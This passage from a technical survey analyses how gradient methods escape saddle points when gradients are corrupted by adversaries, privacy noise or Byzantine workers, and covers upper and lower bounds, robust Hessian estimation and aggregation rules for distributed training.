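The proof centres on what Yin and colleagues call the stuck region, the set of starting points in the ball from which some choice of oracle errors can keep the iterate within distance R for all T steps. This region would be complicated to describe directly, but its width along the escape direction is easy to bound.

Suppose the Hessian at w̃ has an eigenvalue of −γ with unit eigenvector e, and we run descent from two points a distance μ apart along e. At each step, the negative curvature multiplies the gap between the runs by about 1 + γ/β, and the oracle's errors can change the gap by at most 2Δ/β. The Hessian can also differ from its value at w̃ by an amount of order ρR if r is no larger than R.

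If γ is larger than ρR by a logarithmic factor, and μ is at least of order Δ/(ρR), the curvature outweighs both effects from the start. The gap then grows until it is too large for both runs to have stayed within R of their starting points, so at least one has escaped. Since this holds for every pair of points that far apart along e, the stuck region is narrower than μ in that direction. The strip in the quadratic example was 2Δ/λ wide, which matches this estimate up to constants and logarithmic factors when λ is of order ρR.

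The remaining steps determine how small R can be. They treat β and ρ as constants and ignore logarithms:

- The argument detects curvature γ of order R.
- The width μ of the stuck region is of order Δ/R.
- The radius r must be of order √d·μ, or √d·Δ/R, so that at least half the ball lies outside the stuck region.
- The perturbation can raise the loss by an amount of order r², which is dΔ²/R².
- An escape takes about 1/γ steps, or 1/R, and lowers the loss by an amount of order R²/T, which is R³.

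An escape makes progress overall only if R³ is at least of order dΔ²/R², or equivalently, if R⁵ is at least of order dΔ². The smallest usable R is therefore of order Δ^(2/5)d^(1/5), and so is the weakest curvature that the algorithm can detect.

When gradients are exact, μ and the perturbation can both be extremely small, because a tiny initial gap only adds a logarithmic factor to the number of steps. Yin and colleagues prove a gradient bound of ε_g and a curvature bound of order √(ρε_g) for this case, with the dimension appearing only inside a logarithm. Corruption worsens the exponent and adds the factor d^(1/5). The exponent 2/5 might be improvable, since their lower bound for methods that use only the inexact oracle is of order √Δ, and they leave open the gap between the two bounds.

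### The bound at realistic sizes

For Δ = 10⁻⁵ and d = 10⁶, the theorem only guarantees that no Hessian eigenvalue is below about −4,160(√ρ + β), which is weaker than the bound of −β that smoothness already gives. The stated constants and the logarithm make the bound this large. The factor Δ^(2/5)d^(1/5) is only about 0.158, which by itself would be a useful tolerance for a loss whose typical curvature is around 1. The theorem's parameter settings are also unusable for these values, since with β = ρ = 1 its formula for T gives 0.006 descent steps per round.

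Yin and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants, so the theorem is best read as a statement about scaling. Even if √ρ is negligible compared with β, the bound as stated is informative for a model with a million parameters only when Δ is below about 10⁻¹⁵.

The scaling is also restrictive. Even ignoring constants, Δ^(2/5)d^(1/5) is greater than 1 once Δ exceeds 1/√d. If Δ equals σ√ε with σ = 1, the factor stays below 1 only if the adversary controls less than 1/d of the examples, which is one in a million for a model with a million parameters. Reaching Δ = 10⁻⁵ would require ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Distributed training helps because each honest worker averages over its own n examples, which divides the spread by √n. But with 1% of workers Byzantine, each honest worker would still need about a hundred million examples to reduce the corruption part of the error to 10⁻⁵.

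### Estimating the curvature directly

Li and colleagues remove the factor d^(1/5) by estimating the Hessian as well as the gradient. Each example has its own D × D Hessian at w, where D is the number of parameters. Their method flattens these matrices into vectors with D² entries and applies robust mean estimation to the vectors.

With both estimates available, the algorithm no longer needs to search for an escape direction by trial. It has three cases at each iterate:

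- If the estimated gradient is longer than ε_g, take a gradient step.
- If the gradient is shorter but the estimated Hessian has an eigenvalue below −ε_H, move a distance 2ε_H/ρ along its eigenvector, choosing one of the two directions at random.
- Otherwise, stop and return the current point.

Even when the clean gradient is small, the loss may initially rise in one direction along the chosen eigenvector, and the estimated gradient may be too inaccurate to show which direction that is. Choosing between the two directions at random, each with probability ½, makes the first-order effect zero on average, while the negative curvature lowers the loss in both directions.

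If the gradient estimate has error at most ε_g/3 and the Hessian estimate has error at most 2ε_H/9, each gradient step lowers the loss by at least ε_g²/(6β), and each curvature step lowers it by at least 2ε_H³/(9ρ²) on average. When the algorithm stops, the clean gradient has norm at most 4ε_g/3 and the clean Hessian has no eigenvalue below −4ε_H/3. With ε_g = ε_H = 0.1 and β = ρ = G = 1, the expected number of iterations is at most 4,500.

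The general theorem of Li and colleagues makes three assumptions about the clean data, all within a bounded region:

- The per-example losses are bounded below.
- With high probability, each per-example loss has bounded first and second derivatives that change at a bounded rate. These bounds may grow polynomially with D, because they affect the sample size only through logarithms.
- The per-example gradients have spread at most σ_g and the flattened Hessians have spread at most σ_H, again in any single direction.

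Under strong contamination, the algorithm then returns an (O(σ_g√ε), O(σ_H√ε))-second-order stationary point with high probability. Neither tolerance grows with D unless the spreads do.

In the two-weight network, the Hessians at the saddle have a spread of √6, or about 2.4. With 1% corruption, this spread gives a curvature tolerance of about 0.24 times an unspecified constant. The saddle's curvature is −1, so the guarantee excludes it if the constant is below about 4. But σ_H must bound the spread over the whole region, and it reaches about 450 when both weights can range from −10 to 10. The tolerance then rises to about 45 times the constant, and the guarantee no longer excludes the saddle.

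The choice of region therefore matters a great deal, and the theorem requires every iterate to stay inside it. Li and colleagues note that this condition holds for dissipative losses, where descent steps pull the parameters back when they move far from the origin. Adding a penalty on ‖w‖² makes any Lipschitz loss dissipative, but the guarantee then applies to the penalised objective. For their main application, low-rank matrix recovery, they prove that the iterates stay bounded.

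The main drawback is the amount of data required. Robust mean estimation in k dimensions needs about k/ε examples, and a Hessian has k = D² entries, so the requirement is of order D²/ε up to logarithmic factors. For D = 10⁶ and ε = 0.01, this is 10¹⁴ examples, compared with about 10⁸ for the gradient alone. A single Hessian would have 10¹² entries and take up 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Li and colleagues also give a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which is evidence that efficient methods cannot avoid the quadratic dependence on D.

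In return, the Hessian method gives a much tighter curvature guarantee. Li and colleagues give the tolerance of ByzantinePGD as order (εD)^(1/5), which is 6.3 for D = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, and that of their own method as order √ε, which is 0.1 if σ_H is 1. At present, for a model with a million parameters, ByzantinePGD's curvature bound is uninformative and the Hessian method needs more data than is available. The Hessian method is more realistic for problems with a few hundred parameters, needing on the order of nine million examples when D = 300 and ε = 0.01.

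### Newton steps from untrusted workers

Another way to use curvature avoids sending Hessians between machines. Newton's method moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss, but at a saddle this approximation has no minimum because it decreases without bound in some direction. In 2006, Yurii Nesterov and Boris Polyak analysed a version that adds a cubic penalty on the length of the step. The penalty keeps the step finite, while negative curvature still directs it away from the saddle.

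Ghosh, Maity and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Saddle Points in Distributed Newton's Method with Communication Efficiency*, adapt this idea to Byzantine workers. Worker i computes its local gradient g_i and Hessian H_i, and then finds the step s_i that minimises

g_i·s + (γ/2)s·H_i s + (M/6)γ²‖s‖³,

where γ and M are now parameters of the algorithm. It sends only s_i, a vector with as many entries as a gradient. The central machine discards a chosen share of the longest steps, larger than the share of Byzantine workers, and moves along the average of the others. No extra rounds of perturbation are necessary near a saddle.

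Their Theorem 4 guarantees that, within T iterations, some iterate has a gradient norm at most of order T^(−2/3) plus ε_g and no Hessian eigenvalue below about −T^(−1/3) − ε_H. Here ε_g and ε_H bound how far an honest worker's gradient and Hessian can differ from those of the full objective. First-order methods reduce the gradient norm only at the slower rate of T^(−1/2).

There are reasons to doubt the theorem, however. It covers any Byzantine share up to the discarded share, which may be as large as one half, and its error floor does not depend on the Byzantine share. Suppose that all honest workers have the same data, so that ε_g = ε_H = 0 and they all send the same step s. Let 40% of the workers be Byzantine and send −0.99s, and let the central machine discard the longest 50%. The Byzantine steps are slightly shorter than the honest ones, so the machine keeps all of them and only a sixth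 of the honest steps. The average is

(0.4 × (−0.99s) + 0.1s)/0.5 ≈ −0.59s,

which points in the opposite direction to the honest step.

The proof also treats the length of the longest honest step as a constant. But the theorem sets γ = c/T for a constant c, and substituting u = γs into the workers' problem shows that its solution is the ordinary cubic Newton step divided by γ. The solution's length therefore grows in proportion to T, so terms that the proof treats as vanishing may stay the same size however long the algorithm runs.

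Ghosh and colleagues ran their experiments under milder conditions, with 20 workers, of which 10%, 15% or 20% were Byzantine. They tested logistic regression and a nonconvex form of robust regression. The Byzantine workers added noise to their steps, trained on random or flipped labels, or sent a shortened step in the opposite direction. The new method needed at least 48%, 29% and 25% fewer iterations than ByzantinePGD at the three corruption levels, respectively, counting ten local iterations for each round of communication.

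When 20% of workers were Byzantine, the machine discarded 30% of the steps. Even if it kept every Byzantine step, honest steps still made up five sevenths of the average, so reversed steps could slow the method but not reverse its direction. Length-based filtering becomes unsafe against reversed steps when twice the Byzantine share plus the discarded share exceeds 100%. If the discarded share is only slightly larger than the Byzantine share, the threshold is about a third of workers being Byzantine. The experiments therefore support the method at moderate corruption levels, but not across the theorem's full range.

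### Why random noise does less harm than an adversary

Gradients can also be inexact because someone deliberately adds random noise to them. Differential privacy requires that changing one training record has only a small effect on the probability of any outcome, and training methods often achieve this by adding Gaussian noise to each gradient. The noise reduces accuracy, as an adversary's errors do, but it has a very different effect near a saddle.

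In the quadratic example, fresh noise repeatedly moves w₂ away from zero, and the negative curvature amplifies each displacement. An adversary can choose every error to push w₂ back. A robust training method could add noise, but the adversary can more than cancel the effect of the curvature while |w₂| < Δ/λ, so the noise would have to move w₂ to that threshold despite the adversary's errors. Some defences limit such persistent errors by comparing gradients over time, as SafeguardSGD does for the workers in distributed training.

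Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Second-Order Convergence in Private Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization*, use the privacy noise to escape saddle points instead of adding a separate perturbation. Like ByzantinePGD, their algorithm checks whether it has escaped by how far it has moved, and it makes several attempts from the same point.

The proof compares two runs that share all random choices except the Gaussian noise along the escape direction, which has opposite signs in the two runs. The gap between them grows until, with probability at least ¼, at least one run has moved far enough to count as an escape. By symmetry, a single run escapes with probability at least ⅛. Repeating the attempt 35 times reduces the chance of failure to below 1%.

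The result is a gradient tolerance of τ and a curvature tolerance of √(ρτ), which restores the exponent ½. For τ = 10⁻⁵ and ρ = 1, the curvature tolerance is about 0.003, whereas τ^(2/5) is 0.01 before multiplying by d^(1/5). The dimension still matters in the private setting because τ is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to the norm of the noise, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation r in each of d coordinates has a typical norm of r√d.

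Tao and colleagues also report an error in an earlier proof for private optimisation. According to that proof, added Gaussian noise would carry the iterates out of a narrow region around the saddle. But the proof implicitly used exact gradients of F, neglecting the variance of the gradients that the algorithm computed from random samples. The step size was a further sign of the problem, since it suited exact gradients but was too large for sampled ones.

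A direct repair is to treat the sampling and privacy noise as a bounded, arbitrary error and apply the ByzantinePGD theorem. According to Tao and colleagues, this gives only the exponent 2/5. They recover ½ by using the randomness of the noise. They also describe the weaker exponent as unavoidable against an adversary, which is a stronger claim than the √Δ lower bound of Yin and colleagues.

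## How small the gradient and the negative curvature can be made

The methods described so far reach a clean gradient of order σ√ε and a bound on negative curvature that depends on the method. Lower bounds show how much a better method could improve on these results. The corrupted sample may not contain enough information for a better answer. A Δ-inexact oracle reveals only part of what the sample contains, so methods that rely on it can face limits that other methods avoid. Even when the sample contains enough information, extracting it may take an impractical amount of computation.

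### What a corrupted sample hides

Take a model with one parameter w, examples that are single numbers z, and the loss w²/2 − wz. The gradient on an example is w − z, so the clean gradient is w − E[z] and the gradient spread is the standard deviation of z. Consider two possible clean distributions:

- In world A, z is always 0.
- In world B, z equals σ/√ε with probability ε and is 0 otherwise.

The mean of z is 0 in world A and ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε in world B. The variance in world B is σ²(1 − ε), so the spread is at most σ in both.

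In world B, a sample of n examples contains about εn nonzero values, and an adversary who may replace εn examples can set them all to 0. In world A, the adversary does nothing. The algorithm therefore receives n zeros in both worlds. If it returns w, the clean gradient has size |w| in world A and |w − σ√ε| in world B. These sizes add up to at least σ√ε, so one of them is at least σ√ε/2. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, z is 10 in one example out of a hundred in world B, and no method can guarantee a clean gradient below 0.05.

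The number of nonzero values is random and exceeds εn in many samples. Lowering the probability in world B to ε/2 and raising the nonzero value to σ√(2/ε) fixes this. The adversary then runs out of replacements with probability at most e^(−εn/6), which is less than one in ten million for n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01. The change lowers the floor only by a factor of √2.

More data does not help, because the sample is all zeros for every n. Neither does more computation, or telling the algorithm that A and B are the only possibilities. A better method can therefore improve the constant in the σ√ε guarantee but not its order.

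Huber's weaker adversary, who can only add points, can force the same floor. In world B, this adversary adds zeros. In world A, a fraction 1 − ε of the added points have the value σ/√ε and the rest are zero. Both mixtures then have probability ε(1 − ε) on σ/√ε and the remainder on 0. This time the algorithm receives the large values but cannot tell whether they are planted, as in world A, or rare genuine examples, as in world B, so a filter that removes them is right only in world A.

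The loss in this example is strongly convex, so the floor does not come from nonconvexity. The excess loss is (w − E[z])²/2, which is at least εσ²/8 in one of the two worlds. This lower bound has the same order as the upper bound for strongly convex losses.

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the excess loss can be larger. Let w range from −D/2 to D/2 and change the loss to w(σ√ε/2 − z). The clean loss then has slope σ√ε/2 in world A and −σ√ε/2 in world B, so the best values of w lie at opposite ends of the interval. The excess losses of any w in the two worlds add up to Dσ√ε/2, and one of them is at least Dσ√ε/4. Gao and colleagues prove a bound of this order that also includes sampling error. For d ≥ 140 and n ≥ 62,500, they show that there is a smooth convex problem on which any algorithm has, with probability at least ½, an excess loss of order at least

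Dσ√ε + Dσ√(d/n).

Their own algorithm matches this up to logarithmic factors.

The two-world example relies on heavy tails, since world B has values ten standard deviations from the rest when ε = 0.01. If the m-th moment of z is at most σ^m, a value that occurs with probability ε is at most σ/ε^(1/m), and erasing it moves the mean by at most σε^(1−1/m). For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this shift is 0.1 for m = 2, about 0.032 for m = 4 and about 0.018 for m = 8. Apart from a factor of m, the bound σε^(1−1/m) is the rate that efficient methods reach for log-concave data. For Gaussian data with known variance, the adversary can hide a shift of only about 2.5ε, or 0.025.

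An adversary can hide curvature in the same way. Let the loss of an example be z·sin(w + s), where z follows the distribution of world B and s is a fixed phase unknown to the algorithm. The clean objective is σ√ε·sin(w + s), and the gradients and Hessians both have spread at most σ. The adversary again sets every z to 0, so the loss looks flat and the output w cannot depend on s. For some s, that output is a maximum of the clean objective, where the gradient is zero and the second derivative is −σ√ε. Even with unlimited data, therefore, no algorithm can guarantee a curvature tolerance of smaller order than the σ_H√ε that Li and colleagues reach by estimating the Hessian directly.

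### The floor for distributed training

An honest worker in distributed training averages over its own n examples, which not only divides the spread of its message by √n but also brings the distribution closer to a Gaussian. Yin and colleagues give a lower bound for m workers, a fraction α of them Byzantine. They describe a learning problem on which any algorithm's output has, with constant probability, a clean gradient of order at least

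α/√n + √(d/(nm)).

The problem is to estimate the mean μ of a Gaussian distribution with the loss ½‖w − z‖², which is again convex. The clean gradient is w − μ, so any error in the estimated mean is an equal error in the gradient. The first term is the shift that the Byzantine workers can introduce without being detected, and it is proportional to α rather than √α because the data are Gaussian. The second term is the sampling error of all nm examples, which would remain even if every worker were honest.

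Ignoring constants, the Byzantine term is larger than the sampling error term only when m exceeds d/α². If 10% of workers are Byzantine, that requires more than a hundred workers per parameter. For a large model, sampling error therefore makes up most of this lower bound.

Known methods match the lower bound only in some cases. Yin and colleagues show that filtering by variance has an error of order √(α/n) + √(d/(nm)), up to logarithms, when the gradients have Gaussian-like tails. This is optimal when α is a constant fraction, but at α = 1% the corruption term is ten times that of the lower bound, ignoring constants. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values of each coordinate before averaging, has a corruption term of αd/√n. This has the right dependence on α but grows with the dimension. At α = 1%, it is larger than the filter's √(α/n) once d exceeds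 10, again ignoring constants.

The lower bound assumes that all honest workers draw from the same distribution, and differences between their data add a separate floor.

### What an inexact oracle hides

Because a Δ-inexact oracle may return zero wherever the clean gradient is no longer than Δ, a function whose slope never exceeds Δ can look flat everywhere. Yin and colleagues use this to limit the gradient and the curvature at once. For Δ ≤ 1, they consider the functions

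f_s(w) = Δ^(3/2) sin(w/√Δ + s),

where the phase s is unknown. The slope is at most Δ, the second derivative is at most √Δ in size and the third is at most 1. The oracle can return zero at every query, so the algorithm learns nothing about s. Whatever w it outputs, there is a phase for which w/√Δ + s = π/4. With that phase, the slope at w is Δ/√2 and the second derivative is −√Δ/√2.

Their Proposition 1 states that for any algorithm that uses only a Δ-inexact oracle, there is a 1-smooth function with a 1-Lipschitz Hessian for which the output w satisfies

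‖∇F(w)‖ > Δ/2 and λ_min(∇²F(w)) < −√Δ/2.

The informal version in the paper's introduction is that no algorithm can guarantee a gradient below Δ/2 or a smallest eigenvalue above −√Δ/2. The proposition has "and" in place of "or". The proof shows that an algorithm cannot guarantee either bound even by giving up the other, because both failures occur at the same point of the same function.

The limit also applies to randomised algorithms. If s is uniformly random, any output fails in both respects with probability 1/6. So for every randomised algorithm, there is a fixed s for which it fails in both respects with probability at least 1/6.

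The order √Δ follows from the limit on how fast curvature can change. Suppose the second derivative is −h at some point and changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. It can return to zero within a distance of h/ρ, and over that distance the slope changes by order h²/ρ. If this change is less than about Δ, the oracle can hide it. The strongest negative curvature it can hide is therefore of order √(ρΔ), which is 0.1 for Δ = 0.01 and ρ = 1.

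Hills hidden in this way are low. With Δ = 0.01, f_s varies between −0.001 and 0.001, so an algorithm that stops at the top of a hill has a loss at most 0.002 above the minimum. The hidden difference in loss can be larger over a long distance, since a constant slope of Δ changes the loss by DΔ over a distance D.

Such limits also arise in problems where one player chooses x to lower f(x, y) and another chooses y to raise it, with f convex in x and concave in y. The solution here is a saddle point, which would be an obstacle in minimization. For example, (x − a)(y − b) has its saddle point at x = a, y = b, and its partial derivatives are y − b and x − a. If a and b lie between −Z and Z, an oracle can return y and x with an error of at most Z in each. These answers are the same for all such a and b, so an algorithm cannot use them to determine where in that square the solution lies. Pollatos,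 Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the oracle's error is at most Z for each player's gradient, and Z is small compared with the region, then for any deterministic algorithm there is a problem of this kind on which the output lies at least √2·Z from every saddle point.

### Closing the gap between 2/5 and 1/2

Yin and colleagues do not resolve the gap between the √Δ limit and ByzantinePGD's curvature tolerance, which is of order Δ^(2/5)d^(1/5). For a million parameters and Δ = 10⁻⁵, the weaker exponent contributes a factor of about three to this gap, and the dimension contributes a factor of 16.

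The exponent ½ is attainable when the dimension is fixed. An algorithm can estimate each column of the Hessian by querying the oracle at w and at w + te_i, where e_i is a coordinate direction, and dividing the difference by t. The oracle's errors add at most 2Δ/t to the column's error, and the change in the Hessian along the step adds at most ρt/2. With t = 2√(Δ/ρ), each column has an error of at most 2√(ρΔ), so the whole matrix has an error of at most 2√(dρΔ).

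The three-case algorithm of Li and colleagues accepts inexact Hessians from any source. With these estimates, it returns a point with a gradient norm of at most 4Δ and no Hessian eigenvalue below −12√(dρΔ). For d = 100, Δ = 10⁻⁵ and ρ = β = 1, the curvature tolerance is 0.38, whereas the ByzantinePGD theorem, with its unoptimised constants, gives more than 1,300. In low dimension, an algorithm can therefore avoid the weaker exponent against an adversary, contrary to what Tao and colleagues describe.

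The calculation compares less favourably with ByzantinePGD in high dimension. It needs d + 1 queries for every Hessian estimate, and its tolerance grows as √d, while ByzantinePGD's grows as d^(1/5). Ignoring constants and logarithms, it improves on ByzantinePGD only when Δ is below 1/d³.

With unlimited queries, an algorithm could avoid the dimension factor. The same difference quotient gives the curvature along any single direction to within 2√(ρΔ), whatever the dimension. By testing a fine enough grid of directions, the algorithm would find any negative curvature stronger than a constant times √(ρΔ). But the size of the grid grows exponentially with d, so the remaining question is how far an efficient method can reduce the dimension factor.

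The oracle bound also does not cover methods that use the sample for more than gradient estimates. With 1% corruption and spreads of 1, √Δ is about 0.32, while robust Hessian estimation reaches a tolerance of order 0.1. However, it needs a sample size quadratic in the number of parameters.

### What efficient algorithms may be unable to extract

Li and colleagues use robust matrix sensing to give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid this quadratic sample requirement. The task is to recover an unknown d × d matrix M* of rank r from pairs (A_i, y_i). Each A_i has independent Gaussian entries, and y_i is the sum of the entrywise products of A_i and M*, plus noise. An adversary may change both parts of an ε fraction of the pairs. With unlimited computing time, about dr/ε pairs are enough, but the efficient algorithm of Li and colleagues uses about d²r²/ε. For r = 1, d = 1,000 and ε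 = 0.01, these are about 100,000 and 100 million pairs.

An attack on the noiseless version of the problem shows why simpler methods fail. Suppose we write the estimate as UUᵀ and train U on half the squared error. At U = 0, every example, clean or planted, has zero gradient, so a gradient-based filter removes nothing and a first-order method stops there. Yet the clean Hessian at that point has an eigenvalue equal to −2 times the largest eigenvalue of M*, which does not shrink as ε does.

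A better starting point might avoid the problem, but the adversary can make one hard to find. The average of y_iA_i over clean pairs is M*, so its leading eigenvectors point towards the solution. The adversary can plant pairs that cancel this average and leave only noise. Each planted matrix is ordinary Gaussian noise, with a length of about d, plus a component of length at most 2/ε. When d is large, this component barely changes the matrix's length, so a filter based on length does not detect it. Robust mean estimation could find the component that the planted matrices share, but in a space of d² dimensions it needs about d²/ε pairs.

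The formal lower bound applies to statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual examples. Such an algorithm chooses a function q with values between −1 and 1, and an oracle returns the average of q over the corrupted distribution with an error of at most τ. The algorithm can use the answer to choose its next query. Since an average over N examples typically has an error of order 1/√N, a query with tolerance τ corresponds to about 1/τ² examples. Many standard techniques fit this query model, including local search, spectral methods and methods based on moments.

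The theorem of Li and colleagues concerns the easiest case, M* = uuᵀ, and applies for any constant c between 0 and ½. With ε fixed and d large, a statistical-query algorithm that recovers u to within order ε^(1/4) must do one of two things:

- make at least 2^(Ω(d^c))/d^(2−4c) queries, where Ω(d^c) means at least a constant times d^c;
- make at least one query with a tolerance of order 1/d^(1−2c) or finer, which corresponds to about d^(2−4c) examples.

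When c is small, the number of examples is close to d². In the hard cases, u has length of order ε^(1/4), so the difficulty is doing noticeably better than the answer u = 0.

The proof makes u hard to find among many candidates. For a given y, the clean matrices are Gaussian, shifted slightly in the direction of uuᵀ. The planted pairs cancel this shift, which even Huber's adversary can do. The data then differ from pure noise in a subtler way, along one direction in a space of d² dimensions.

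In d dimensions, there are at least 2^(d^c) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most of order d^(c−1/2). The proof uses these vectors as the candidates for the direction of u. The correlation between the corrupted distributions for any two candidates is proportional to the fourth power of their inner product, so it is at most of order d^(4c−2). A query with a tolerance much coarser than the square root of this correlation can rule out only a tiny share of the candidates. The algorithm therefore needs either finer queries or a huge number of coarse ones.

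This evidence does not prove that every efficient algorithm needs d² examples, since one that works with individual examples in some other way could need fewer. Parity functions, which give the sum of an unknown subset of input bits modulo 2, are a precedent. Statistical-query algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn them, but Gaussian elimination learns them quickly when the examples contain no errors. Li and colleagues mention that a similar lower bound holds, under certain assumptions, for algorithms based on low-degree polynomials, but these algorithms are also a restricted class.

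The theorem is also asymptotic. With c = ¼, it covers algorithms whose queries correspond to about d examples. If the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1, such an algorithm needs 2^(d^(1/4))/d queries. This is only about 3,300 for d = 10⁶, but about 10²² for d = 10⁸.

Li and colleagues take their bound as evidence that a dimension-free curvature guarantee is about as hard to obtain as an estimate of the full Hessian, and that robust gradients alone are not enough. But the hard cases come from a single family of problems, and other nonconvex losses may be easier. Even in matrix sensing, the need for a number of examples quadratic in d depends on the adversary being able to change the matrices A_i. If the adversary can change only the measurements y_i, earlier algorithms succeed with a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

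## Distributed training with workers that send arbitrary gradients

Large models usually train on many machines. Typically, a server holds the parameters w and sends them to m workers. Each worker computes the gradient of the loss on its own data and returns it. The server then averages the m gradients and uses the average to update w. Federated learning applies the same scheme to phones or hospitals that keep their data private.

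If the server averages the workers' gradients, an adversary who controls one worker and knows the other gradients can make the average equal any vector. The usual defence is to replace the average with a robust aggregator, a rule that bounds the influence of a minority of messages. The server then has an inexact gradient, and the earlier arguments about descent apply. But honest workers with different data send different gradients, so the adversary can disguise a harmful gradient as ordinary variation between workers.

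### Byzantine workers and poisoned workers

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compares two adversaries, each controlling f of the m workers. In the Byzantine model, the adversary sees every message between the honest workers and the server, coordinates the f workers, and chooses what they send in each round. In data poisoning, the f workers run the correct program, but on datasets the adversary built before training.

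A worker with poisoned data sends gradients of one fixed loss function. In logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, these gradients also have length at most 1, and they are similar at nearby parameters. A Byzantine worker can send vectors of any length, and the vector it sends near a saddle point can be unrelated to the one it sends a step later.

A Byzantine worker can send the same gradients as a worker with poisoned data, so a guarantee against f Byzantine workers also covers f poisoned workers. But the guarantee depends on the number of corrupted workers, not the number of corrupted examples. If an adversary replaces 1% of the examples on every worker, no worker is fully honest, and theorems that assume an honest majority do not apply.

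In this section, f of the m workers are Byzantine, and α = f/m. Honest worker i has objective F_i, and the clean objective F is the average of F_i over the m − f honest workers.

### Rules for combining the workers' gradients

Suppose five workers send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 100 for one coordinate of the gradient. The mean is 20.84. The median and the trimmed mean that drops one value at each end are both 1.1, close to the mean of the four honest values, 1.05. Coordinate-wise rules repeat this calculation for each of the d coordinates, so small errors in many coordinates can add up to a long error vector. Iterative filtering avoids this by applying the variance-based filter described earlier to whole gradients.

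Yin and colleagues bound the error of all three rules when every honest worker draws n examples from the same distribution. The table gives their rates for α = 0.1, n = 10,000, m = 100 and d = 100, with constants set to 1 and logarithms left out. The last row is their statistical lower bound.

| Rule | Byzantine error | Sampling error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | α√(d/n) = 0.010 | d/√(nm) + √d/n = 0.101 | 0.111 |
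| Trimmed mean | αd/√n = 0.100 | d/√(nm) = 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Iterative filtering | √(α/n) = 0.003 | √(d/(nm)) = 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Lower bound | α/√n = 0.001 | √(d/(nm)) = 0.010 | 0.011 |

The median's extra term √d/n arises because the median and mean of a skewed distribution differ. Averaging n examples on each worker shrinks this difference only to order 1/n per coordinate, and adding workers does not shrink it further. With d = 10,000, the total bounds rise to about 10 for the median and 20 for the trimmed mean, but only to 0.10 for filtering. Because these are upper bounds, the median may not beat the trimmed mean in practice.

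Recent work replaces such rule-by-rule analyses with a single condition. An aggregator A is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors g_1, …, g_m and any set S of m − f workers,

‖A(g_1, …, g_m) − ḡ_S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖g_i − ḡ_S‖² over i in S),

where ḡ_S is the average over S. The condition has to hold for every S because the server does not know which workers are honest. A small κ means that the output stays close to the honest average whenever the honest workers roughly agree.

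No rule can make κ arbitrarily small. Suppose m − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. If the zeros are the honest messages, they agree perfectly, so the rule must return 0. But the honest set might instead consist of all f ones and m − 2f of the zeros. Its average is f/(m − f) and its variance is f(m − 2f)/(m − f)², so returning 0 satisfies the condition only if

κ ≥ f/(m − 2f).

With 10% Byzantine workers the minimum is 0.125, and with 40% it is 2. The same example shows that robustness causes an error when every worker is honest, because the true mean is then f/m and the rule still returns 0.

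*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) lists proven values of κ for common aggregation rules. The paper's own rule, which limits the influence of vectors far from the centre, has κ = 2f/(m − 3f), or 0.29 when 10% of workers are Byzantine. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the messages, has a proven κ of 4(1 + f/(m − 2f))², or 5.1 at the same percentage. It stays above 4 however few workers are Byzantine.

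The condition can depend implicitly on the dimension d, because it sums the variance over all d coordinates. Boudou and colleagues use a stricter version that replaces this sum on the right-hand side with the largest variance in any single direction. Methods that examine the covariance of the gradients can satisfy the stricter version, and their error then has no factor of d.

### A floor set by honest disagreement

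The guarantee also needs a limit on how much the honest workers disagree. Under (G, B)-heterogeneity,

average of ‖∇F_i(w) − ∇F(w)‖² over honest i ≤ G² + B²‖∇F(w)‖² for all w.

Here G measures disagreement among the workers' gradients; earlier it stood for the starting gap in the loss. Two examples show what G and B measure. If two workers have gradients w − 1 and w + 1, each differs from the average by 1 at every w, so G = 1 and B = 0. If their gradients are w and 3w, they share a minimum at 0 but disagree in proportion to the average gradient 2w, so G = 0 and B = ½. No bound with B = 0 holds in the second example, because the disagreement grows without limit as w does.

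Combining the two conditions gives an oracle whose squared error is at most κG² + κB²‖∇F(w)‖². Gaucher and colleagues prove this reduction and use it to transfer results about inexact gradients to Byzantine training. Their convergence rates assume that F is strongly convex, but the reduction does not. Put into the descent inequality for β-smooth losses, with steps w⁺ = w − g/β, it gives

F(w⁺) ≤ F(w) − ((1 − κB²)‖∇F(w)‖² − κG²)/(2β).

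Adding this up over T rounds bounds the average squared gradient:

average of ‖∇F(w_t)‖² ≤ 2β(F(w_0) − F*)/((1 − κB²)T) + κG²/(1 − κB²),

where F* is the minimum of F. The first term vanishes as training continues. The other is the error floor, which is zero if the honest workers have G = 0. The result requires κB² < 1, because otherwise the aggregation error can be as long as the gradient itself.

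Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, show that an analysis that knows only κ, G and B cannot lower this floor. Their example has one parameter and two honest workers with losses

(ξ + a)w²/2 + bw and (ξ − a)w²/2 − bw.

The clean objective is ξw²/2, and each worker's gradient differs from ξw by aw + b in size. An aggregator may therefore return ξw − √κ(aw + b) and still satisfy its condition. Gradient descent then converges to a point where the clean gradient equals √κb/(1 − √κa/ξ). Ruan and colleagues choose values of a and b that give a squared gradient of the claimed order except when κB² is close to 1. Setting a = √κB²ξ and b = G√(1 − κB²) makes the squared gradient exactly κG²/(1 − κB²), even when κB² is close to 1.

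The lower bound covers both the squared gradient norm and the loss gap, and the clean objective is strongly convex. The example has no Byzantine workers, so all the harm comes from an aggregator that performs badly but still meets the condition. The example shows the limit of what κ alone can guarantee. An adversary facing a particular rule, such as the trimmed mean, may be able to do less harm.

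### How many Byzantine workers are too many

When honest workers disagree, training can break down well before half of the workers are Byzantine. Suppose that out of 100 workers, 25 report the loss (w − c)²/2 for some number c, 25 report (w + c)²/2, and 50 report a loss of zero everywhere. One group of 25 is Byzantine, but the server cannot tell which.

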